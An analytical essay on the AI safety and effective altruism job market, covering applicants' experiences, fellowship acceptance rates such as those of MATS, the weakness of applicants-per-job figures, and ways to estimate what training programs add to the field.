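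The author had gone to several conferences, spoken to dozens of people and read most of 80,000 Hours' advice, and believed as a result that EA organizations were very short of talent and that a job would be easy to get. 80,000 Hours published its corrections in November 2018, about nine months into this search. The author also kept applying because some early rounds went well, and because 80,000 Hours sent emails about EA jobs but never about biosecurity, one of the author's main alternatives. The author wanted employers to state how many people had applied last time, how many would be personally invited to apply, and how long the process would take.

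Other job seekers added their own numbers in the comments.

| Applicant | Period | Applications | Time spent on them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the post | 12 months, 2018–19 | 20 | About 300 hours | No offer |
| Former employee of an EA organization | 2018 | 7 | About 100 hours | A fixed-term research post, a six-week internship and a place at a short AI safety camp |
| Organizer of two EA groups | About 5 months, 2018 | 8 organizations | About 70 hours, plus a 60-hour paid trial | Two offers; joined CEA |
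| Recent graduate of a leading university | 7 months | More than 20 | Not given | No offer |

Open Philanthropy had referred the organizer who joined CEA to an event that CEA ran in spring 2018 for people interested in operations, and the organizer applied for most of the posts afterward. CEA gave them a paid trial of a week and a half, with about as many openings as candidates. This was around the time 80,000 Hours was calling for operations staff, and it suggests that a fairly junior person could get some of those jobs if an employer had already noticed them. The recent graduate had been very active in student EA groups, and well-informed people had expected them to join an EA organization. The rejections worsened their depression and anxiety, and they stopped thinking of themselves as part of the movement.

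These accounts show that well-qualified people could fail repeatedly, but not how often it happened. Someone with 20 rejections has more reason to write about job hunting than someone who got the first job they tried for. The author agreed that they had probably applied for more jobs than most people, though several readers had written privately to describe similar experiences. The comments are biased the other way, since both people who listed their hours in detail had found work. One of them felt able to risk posting partly because they had a full-time job at an EA organization. That commenter had started the search with more than $10,000 in savings and parents they could move back in with, and thought the movement was losing people who had neither.

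### Open Philanthropy's 2018 analyst round

Three of these four people had applied to be research analysts at Open Philanthropy in 2018, and none of them joined. Each spent 16 to 22 hours applying, and the organizer received $1,100 for theirs. The organizer wrote that many hundreds of people had applied, and guessed that staff had spent about 500 hours grading the main test and interviewing the remaining candidates. Open Philanthropy gave 12 people trials and hired five. That would be about 100 hours of grading and interviewing per hire and, if 500 people applied, one hire per 100 applicants.

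The manager of the round replied to the author that Open Philanthropy had turned down "tons of applicants with quite impressive resumes". The manager concluded that there were plenty of able people but that Open Philanthropy was poor at putting them to use. This is unusually strong evidence that a lack of talent was not the main limit, because employers usually have an interest in saying that the people they rejected weren't good enough. The manager still wanted more applications, because some recent hires had said they probably wouldn't have applied without encouragement, and staff who were short of time could reject more people at each stage.

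### Senior posts and junior posts

A reader of 80,000 Hours' 2018 explanations had already suggested how employers could be short of staff and still reject people like these. The reader divided jobs into two classes that only roughly match senior and junior.

Organizations would hire almost everyone who met their standard for senior posts, but that standard was high even for the movement. A candidate might need to be ready to run a research group or manage an organization's operations, or have a record of expert work. Such people add little to managers' workload because they either manage others or need hardly any supervision.

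More people can do the work in junior posts, but the need for supervision limits how many juniors organizations can hire. Even a senior employee who did nothing but manage juniors could not manage dozens at a time, so there will be fewer places than talented candidates.

One more qualified applicant for a senior post therefore gives the organization an employee it would not otherwise have had, while one more for a junior post at best lets it hire someone slightly better. The reader thought that improvement could matter a great deal, since an excellent junior might be worth three times as much as a very good one. If so, employers have good reason to encourage as many junior applicants as possible, while the applicants bear most of the burden.

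80,000 Hours estimated that the surveyed organizations had hired only 30 to 50 people in the previous year. The author's 20 applications equaled two-fifths to two-thirds of that number, though some went to organizations outside the survey. With so few jobs available, the same few dozen candidates probably competed with one another repeatedly.

The distinction still seemed to hold years later. In a discussion of the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum results, one employer wrote that there were tens or hundreds of people they would be keen to hire as researchers, but that people who could develop a research strategy and carry it out on their own were much harder to find.

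Another commenter in 2019 worried that the imbalance might reverse within a few years. If EA organizations grew quickly, they might use up the available candidates by hiring some and discouraging the rest, much as the cobweb model predicts. But people were still looking for work at EA organizations in 2023. That August and September, 91 people answered a questionnaire about their search. About 70 percent were students, recent graduates or early-career professionals with less than ten years' experience. Of the 84 who described how they felt about the search, 75 expressed stress, frustration or other negative feelings. The 19 who gave interviews had been looking for four months on average, and one for three years.

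The 2023 questionnaire went out mainly through online groups for EA members and job seekers. People who had found work quickly had less reason to join these groups or reply, so the answers describe those who were still looking. Several interviewees became suspicious when an employer readvertised a job that had drawn hundreds of applicants. The person who ran the questionnaire had overseen failed searches as a hiring manager, and said they usually failed because the requirements were too specific or the salary was too low.

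### How selective the fellowships are

Fellowships now have the most applicants. MATS accepted 33 percent of its applicants in summer 2022. By summer 2025 it accepted 4.3 percent of those who completed the first stage, or about 7 percent of those who completed every stage. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports 98 fellows and its *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) reports 1,454 completed applications, which puts the second rate at 6.7 percent. A program can look much more selective if it counts unfinished applications, and few programs explain which figure they quote.

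Applications to MATS have grown faster than places. For summer 2026, completed applications rose by half to 2,210, while MATS announced 120 places, about a fifth more than the year before (*Summer 2026*). After removing duplicates, MATS had 2,203 applicants. The next table shows how many reached each stage, using MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026).

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
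|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or team | 189 | 8.6% |
| Offered a place | 126 | 5.7% |

MATS had more than 17 applicants for each offer, but its mentors ranked only 1.5 people per offer. The 63 people who were ranked but got no offer went on a waiting list. Mentors therefore wanted more people than received offers, though the surplus was much smaller than the number of applications suggests. The true surplus may be larger, since mentors have little reason to rank many more people than they can take. MATS had also used scores generated by a language model to remove almost 1,200 applicants before any mentor saw them.

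Other programs were even more selective. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts the acceptance rates of many fellowships below 3 percent, and a program with 129 alumni puts its own at about 3 percent. But *Talent Constraints* also reports that many technical fellowships often left places empty, as did at least a few of the 15 to 20 governance programs. A program that rejects 97 percent of applicants and still has empty places is rejecting people it doesn't consider good enough. *Talent Constraints* suggests that some of them were good enough anyway, because staff who receive thousands of applications can spend very little time on each. Readers cannot tell which programs the unpublished figures cover, or whether the most popular programs were more willing to share their numbers.

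MATS's own analysis supports the suspicion that selection is partly luck. MATS (2026) compared what applicants had submitted with how mentors later rated them, and found that the applications explained 8 to 34 percent of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. CodeSignal scores, which MATS had paid to collect from more applicants in 2024, predicted who got in but had almost no relation to the later ratings. The test may still have been useful, because mentors rated only the people they admitted, most of whom had done well on it, and a test can separate good applicants from bad ones without ranking the good ones. The ratings were also crude, since all four scores mostly reflected one overall impression. Still, a rejection from MATS is weak evidence that someone could not do the work.

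According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026), about 26 percent of the summer 2026 applicants had applied to MATS before, and mentors ranked 15.2 percent of them, compared with 6.2 percent of first-time applicants. Some had probably improved, but people who came close the first time may also have been the most likely to reapply. These records cover every applicant, whereas the personal accounts come only from people who chose to write them. However, the records cover only one well-known program, which may attract stronger applicants than most.

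People also apply to several fellowships at once. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recorded spending 22 hours on MATS alone: four on the general form, 13 on applications to particular mentors, two on the CodeSignal test and three on a work test. The application did not lead to an offer, but yeedrag recommended taking care over MATS's general form because most other fellowships asked similar questions and applicants could reuse the polished answers.

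An acceptance rate of 3 percent overstates how hard it is to get into at least one fellowship when people apply to several. Someone with a 3 percent chance at each of ten programs would have a 26 percent chance of at least one offer if the decisions were independent. The decisions aren't independent, because the programs look for similar things and applicants may reuse their answers, so strong applicants tend to receive several offers while weak ones tend to receive none, however many programs they apply to.

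### Experienced professionals in 2026

In 2026, interviewers spoke with 18 experienced professionals who had made a serious effort to move into AI safety, and with seven people who ran organizations or matched candidates with employers. The professionals had worked for 15 years on average, in fields including technology, law, government and health care. Thirteen of them called the move the most complicated career change they had attempted.

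The seven people on the hiring side described enormous interest. One organization received 670 applications for a single special-projects job, and one hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who seemed ready to advance immediately. Others had trouble with applicant quality. Some applicants had tailored their résumés so closely to the advertisement that the experience could not be real, and they could not discuss it when a recruiter called. At one organization, people with impressive operations résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled.

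Some of the professionals thought employers did not know how to judge them. Five people on the hiring side said they screened for shared values partly by asking about events attended, programs completed and similar things, which people mostly learn about inside the community. Three organizations said they had difficulty judging credentials from elsewhere. One reader of the interviews, who had more than 20 years in public health, reported that several people had told her former government employees were too rigid for AI work. Yet governance employers told MATS in late 2025 that direct experience of government was what they most often lacked. If employers miss good candidates in this way, then few applicants seem to meet the bar partly because employers fail to recognize some who do.

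The process was also slow. One senior professional went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Seven of the 18 no longer felt able to keep trying, and five had begun building their own projects. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs to make the move. Three had won a career-transition grant or a paid fellowship.

These numbers cannot be used to calculate a success rate. Most of the professionals came forward after the interviewers published an earlier article about problems in AI safety hiring, which would have appealed most to people who had experienced those problems. The interviewers also did not separate those who had found a job from those still looking. They were testing their own possible solution too, which may have made them attentive to faults in the existing system. The group on the hiring side was too small to represent employers in general,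 but its members had less reason to complain about too many applicants than the applicants had to complain about rejection.

Seven interviewees wanted better feedback, and many candidates had received none. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, last updated in September 2026, argues that every program should at least send a rejection letter that points people to other opportunities and ways to improve, and provides two templates. Sending these letters would take little effort and might keep good applicants from giving up, but it would not create more places.

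### Why applicants per job is a weak measure

A job with 670 applicants doesn't prove that there is a surplus of candidates, because the same person may apply for many jobs and most applicants may be unsuitable. If a field has 100 vacancies and 200 job seekers who each apply for 20 of them, employers receive 4,000 applications, or 40 per vacancy, although there are only two job seekers for each job.

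Whether there is a shortage or a surplus then depends on how many people meet the employers' standard. The table shows two cases, assuming that applications are spread evenly and employers hire a suitable person whenever one is still available.

| | Few suitable people | Many suitable people |
|---|---|---|
| Vacancies | 100 | 100 |
| People looking | 200 | 200 |
| Applications per vacancy | 40 | 40 |
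| People who meet the standard | 60 | 150 |
| Suitable applicants per vacancy | 12 | 30 |
| Vacancies left empty | 40 | 0 |
| Suitable people left without a job | 0 | 50 |

Employers in both fields see 40 applicants per job. In the first field, 40 jobs stay empty, and training more people to the standard would help fill them. In the second, 50 suitable people have no job, and training more people would only add to that number. If everyone applied for ten jobs instead of 20, applicants per job would halve in both fields, but the number of hires would stay the same.

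Counting only suitable applicants does not solve the problem, because the same people apply for several jobs. In the first field, each employer sees 12 good candidates, but all the employers are drawing on the same 60 people, and one that moves slowly may lose all 12. The hiring manager who found 20 promising people in every round could be in a field with only one such person per vacancy if each of them applied for 20 jobs. If each applied for five, there would be four.

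AI tools make the number of applications a worse measure of interest in AI safety work, because they reduce the time an application takes. The interviewers estimated that 500 people spending four hours each on one job would use 2,000 hours. If 90 percent of the applications were careless and took almost no time, the other 50 would still take 200 hours. An employer who sees applications double in a year cannot tell whether more people want to work in AI safety or the same people are sending more applications.

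A better measure would be the number of different people who reached at least one final stage but got no offers, counted separately for junior and senior posts. No single employer can count them, but Talent Commons, Kairos's shared database of candidates, might make it possible if enough programs and employers joined and recorded their final decisions.

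## What became of people who went through training programs

Whether a program eased the shortages that leaders described depends on what its graduates did next. Admissions records only show who was offered a place, and programs mostly report what graduates did as a single number, the share of alumni who now work in the field.

### The published shares

MATS gives the best-known figures. When it was three and a half years old and had trained more than 450 people, it wrote that 80 percent of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that 10 percent had co-founded startups in the field that were still active. In its call for summer 2026, MATS gave roughly the same percentages for all alumni and no longer specified that the startups were active. It gave no response rate or definition of safety work with these figures, so readers can't tell how it counted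 alumni it had lost touch with or those who joined an AI company to work on something else.

MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies, about 27 percent if it wrote to everyone it had trained. The unsigned analysis of MATS alumni says that respondents were heavily skewed toward the engaged and successful. Its table of 106 respondents implies that about 95 percent were at an AI safety organization and 81 percent at a frontier AI company. Both can be true only if most respondents counted a company's safety team as a safety organization. The analysis's text gives a lower range for safety organizations, from 50 to more than 80 percent. There is no evidence that MATS's figure of 80 percent working on safety came from this survey. If it did, about 98 of the 123 were, and the true share among 450 alumni could be anywhere from 22 to 94 percent, depending on the people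 who didn't reply. MATS probably knows more than that, because it stays in contact with many alumni and can look others up.

A smaller follow-up had less encouraging results. About five months after its spring 2024 extension ended, MATS contacted the 36 people who had taken part. Of these, 61 percent were working full-time on AI safety and 17 percent had no job. A third were doing independent research, and 6 percent worked at technical safety organizations, which is two people if the figures cover the whole group. MATS found no clear successes at frontier companies. Yet in the 2025 survey, all four respondents from this extension are listed as working at a frontier company. They may have moved there after the follow-up, or the four who replied may have been the ones who had done well.

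In these figures, "working on AI safety" includes both people living on short research grants and people with permanent jobs, although only the second group has filled employers' vacancies.

For other programs, the main source is Christopher Clay, who had earlier complained that programs trained too many researchers. He reviewed more than 600 profiles of people from nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI, ERA and the Tarbell program for journalists. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, his data also suggest that around 80 percent stayed in the field. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because MATS supplied about a third of the profiles. Clay has also said that he had no formal definition of AI safety work and judged the profiles quickly by eye. Some of the people were still in a fellowship, which would have raised the share if he counted them.

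About a fifth of the people in Clay's data had done more than one fellowship. Eleven percent went on to another fellowship afterward, including 7 percent of MATS fellows and 20 percent of ERA fellows. A second fellowship may be a sensible step for a beginner, but people doing one have stayed in the field without yet finding a job in it.

### What would have happened anyway

Suppose 100 people complete a fellowship and 80 of them go into AI safety. If 60 would have done so without it, the program added 20 people. In general,

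counterfactual effect = share who enter − share who would have entered anyway.

Programs publish the share of their fellows who go on to work in the field. Nobody can directly observe the share who would have done so without the program, but it is likely to be high, because programs choose applicants who already have relevant skills and want to work in the field. The table shows three hypothetical programs with 100 fellows each.

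| Whom the program admits | Enter the field | Would have entered anyway | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed applicants | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Only the very strongest applicants | 90 | 85 | 5 |
| Able people who are undecided | 40 | 10 | 30 |

The program with the best placement record adds the fewest people, and the one with the worst record adds the most.

MATS's policy is closest to the second row. Ryan Kidd, its co-director, told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that MATS picks the best people rather than those it can change most. He described alumni as "overdetermined to be great researchers", meaning that several things besides MATS would have led them there. He favors this policy because he thinks strong people will soon lead research and make room for others. He also expects relatively few people to account for most of the impact, in which case the number of people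 trained is a poor measure of what a program achieves.

Programs can also help people enter the field sooner. If the 60 people in the first example start a year earlier because of the fellowship, the field gains 60 years of work. If the 20 added people each stay for five years, it gains another 100, so counting only those 20 would miss more than a third of the benefit.

*Talent Constraints* cites a 2024 MATS report as pointing to a significant counterfactual effect, but Kidd told Haimes that counterfactuals remained hard to see. MATS's account of winter 2023–24 lists what its 63 fellows said they might have done that winter without the program. Independent alignment research without a mentor was named by 24 percent, and a job at a technology company outside alignment by 21 percent. Fellows could give several answers, so the two groups may overlap. The first group would have been working on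 safety anyway, though probably less well. MATS may have drawn the second group into the field, or only brought forward a move they were already planning. The question covered only one winter, and people's guesses about what they would otherwise have done are not very reliable.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, has said that the organization "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS." This is better evidence than a general feeling of having benefited, because a founder knows how an organization came about, although MATS chose the quotation for a recruitment advertisement.

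In the 2025 survey, alumni also reported how MATS had helped them. They mentioned greater skill 32 times, a stronger résumé 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. The analysis's conclusion that alumni named skills less often than connections and credentials is true only if the last three answers are combined.

The distinction affects how much a program adds. Better skills make someone more useful wherever they work. A line on a résumé mostly helps an employer choose one applicant over another, so if 20 fellows get jobs that 20 equally able outsiders would otherwise have got, the field has not grown. But employers sometimes leave a post empty because they can't judge any of the candidates, and a trusted reference then lets them hire someone. Employers told MATS in late 2025 that they relied above all on references from colleagues, so this may happen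 fairly often.

The best attempt to separate a program's effect from participants' earlier plans concerns the 2022 AI Safety Fundamentals course on alignment, which later became part of BlueDot. Its organizers received 450 applications and made 342 offers. From the application forms, they judged that 18 of the people admitted, or 5 percent, were already working on AI safety. They later searched for each person online and sent out a survey in January 2024, and counted 123 people, or 37 percent, working on it roughly full-time.

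Of the 105 additional people, 85 had already written in their applications that they wanted a career in AI safety, and the organizers claimed only to have helped them get there sooner or do better work. The other 20 had expressed no such interest, and the organizers believed that most of them would not have entered the field without the course. Estimates of how many people the course added therefore range from about 20, or 6 percent of the class, to 105. At the reported cost of £440 per student, each added person cost about £7,500 on the lower estimate and £1,400 on the upper one.

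Neither figure reliably measures the course's effect. Some of the 85 might have given up on the idea without the course, and some of the 20 might have become interested because of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The 108 applicants who received no offer would have made a useful comparison, because they were also exposed to ChatGPT.

### Which jobs alumni took

A program could add many people to the field without supplying the kinds of people leaders asked for. MATS's list of employers includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, RAND and METR, which together employ more than 200 alumni. A newcomer can do research at these organizations, but the list doesn't include anyone's job. The 2025 survey likewise sorted people by type of employer.

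Kidd told Haimes that relatively few alumni had taken Amplifier roles, although he considered Amplifiers the main hiring need at organizations of ten to 30 people. The exceptions he named included Claire Short, who became a research manager at MATS and founded a mentorship program for women, which he believed was no longer running. Kidd himself was in the first cohort. But a program that selects for research ability mostly produces researchers, and he said that the field had no good way of training Amplifiers.

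The fellows were also mostly early in their careers. In winter 2023–24, 48 percent were studying for a degree and 10 percent had a PhD. Employers in late 2025 most wanted senior researchers who could supervise, and few of these fellows could have met that need within two years.

MATS has done more to supply founders, whom leaders have repeatedly asked for. If its figure is right, one in ten alumni has helped start an organization. Several alumni can start one together, so there are fewer organizations than founders. New organizations also need managers, so they add to the shortage of managers while easing the shortage of founders.

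Alumni may eventually ease the shortage of supervisors. Kidd said that the very best alumni had become MATS mentors and were leading teams at AI companies, and that many others mentored at AI Safety Camp or SPAR during the program or soon after. For the next summer program, 275 people applied to be MATS mentors, and he estimated that MATS had been unable to use 100 to 150 good candidates. Around the same time, employers reported having too few people to supervise juniors. Both can be true because mentoring a fellow lasts a few months and MATS's research managers share the work, whereas an employer has to supervise a new hire for as long as the person stays.

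*Talent Constraints* gives an example of a program filling one of the less common roles, field-building. Its compiler had organized an effective altruism community before joining the field-building track of the Astra Fellowship, and could not imagine becoming a field-builder from outside the AI safety community without something similar. This is one person's opinion, but employers say they struggle to fill field-building jobs.

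### The 2026 graduates and the size of the field

The 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows expected in 2026 will need jobs, and nobody is sure how large the field is. *Talent Constraints* found no careful estimate more recent than 2023 and called for a new count. Rougher estimates range from Abramovitch's 1,400, which a Coefficient Giving grantmaker thought too low, to the few thousand given by 80,000 Hours and by Kairos and Constellation.

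The field would gain 1,800 people if 80 percent of 2,250 fellows entered it. Some fellows take two places, so the second column of results assumes that a fifth of the places go to people who already hold another, which reduces the gain to 1,440.

| Size of the field now | Growth if each place is a different person | Growth if a fifth of places are repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 129% | 103% |
| 3,000 | 60% | 48% |
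| 5,000 | 36% | 29% |

These rates assume that nobody leaves and that none of the fellows already work in AI safety. Funding may not limit this growth, since Coefficient Giving expected its commitments to nearly triple in 2026. Supervision is a harder limit. MATS's 2024 interviews produced an estimate of five to ten researchers per manager, so 1,800 new researchers would need 180 to 360 more managers.

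The 80 percent figure is therefore a poor forecast for the class of 2026. It describes people who finished when fewer graduates were competing for jobs, and most of them attended a program that employers know well. *Talent Constraints* predicted lower shares for short or remote programs. Timing also matters. Kidd recalled that in the summer of 2022, when funding was plentiful, many people moved to the Bay Area to work on AI safety, but very few got jobs. He thought they had come about two years too soon.

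Governance has a similar problem on a smaller scale. *Talent Constraints* gives a rough guess that the number of people finishing governance and policy fellowships each year was in the mid-hundreds. A think tank job would count as a success for any of them, although employers complained most about candidates who had never worked in government.

### How to measure a program's effect

The most useful comparison would be with people who almost got in. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* calls them "near misses", applicants who would have been a good fit but for whom there was no room. MATS put 63 people on its waiting list for summer 2026. If it recorded where they and that summer's fellows were working two or three years later, the difference between the two groups would be a fair first estimate of what the fellowship added.

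Applications are only weakly related to later performance. This makes it harder for MATS to choose fellows, but it would help in comparing applicants just above and just below the admission line. If luck largely decides who lands just above the line, the two groups should be similar to begin with. Choosing at random among the borderline candidates would make them more similar still.

With one cohort, researchers could detect only a large effect. If 80 percent of people with offers and 60 percent of those on the waiting list entered the field, the 20-point difference would have a margin of error of about 14 points. With three cohorts of that size, the margin would fall to about eight points.

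Comparing people just above and just below a cutoff is also useful only if the cutoff affects their chance of getting a place. In 2026 MATS scored applicants and sent about 600 of them to the final stage. The MATS analysis of its selection found that applicants near the bottom of the final stage almost never got a place, so people just above that cutoff had almost the same chance as people just below it.

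Some applicants who narrowly miss a place in MATS go to Astra or another fellowship, and some apply to MATS again. Comparing these applicants with MATS participants would then measure MATS against the next-best program, and understate the effect of fellowships as a whole.

MATS already has much of the information needed to compare the careers of its fellows with those of the applicants it rejected. Its analysis draws on applications from five cohorts, the earliest in summer 2024, so people rejected then have had two years to find other work. The summary of that analysis, which covers 31 studies, reports no such comparison. The application form asked people whether they had applied before but not when, and the summary recommends recording the earlier cohort and outcome in future.

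After its 2023 fellowship, ERA described what some former fellows were doing but wrote that this was not proof of impact. It was evaluating its impact separately and said it might publish the results. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay's account of his data, lists questions that others could answer, including what share of alumni are still in the field after one, two and three years.

Comparing alumni with applicants who narrowly missed admission would show whether people entered the field, but not whether they took the jobs leaders wanted filled. To learn that, programs would have to ask all their alumni at fixed intervals for their job title, their level and how many people they supervise, then sort the answers into the categories used in the talent-needs surveys. Looking up those who don't reply, as the organizers of the 2022 course did, would keep successful alumni from dominating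 the results. Employers could also record, for each fellow they hire, whether they would otherwise have hired the runner-up or left the post empty.
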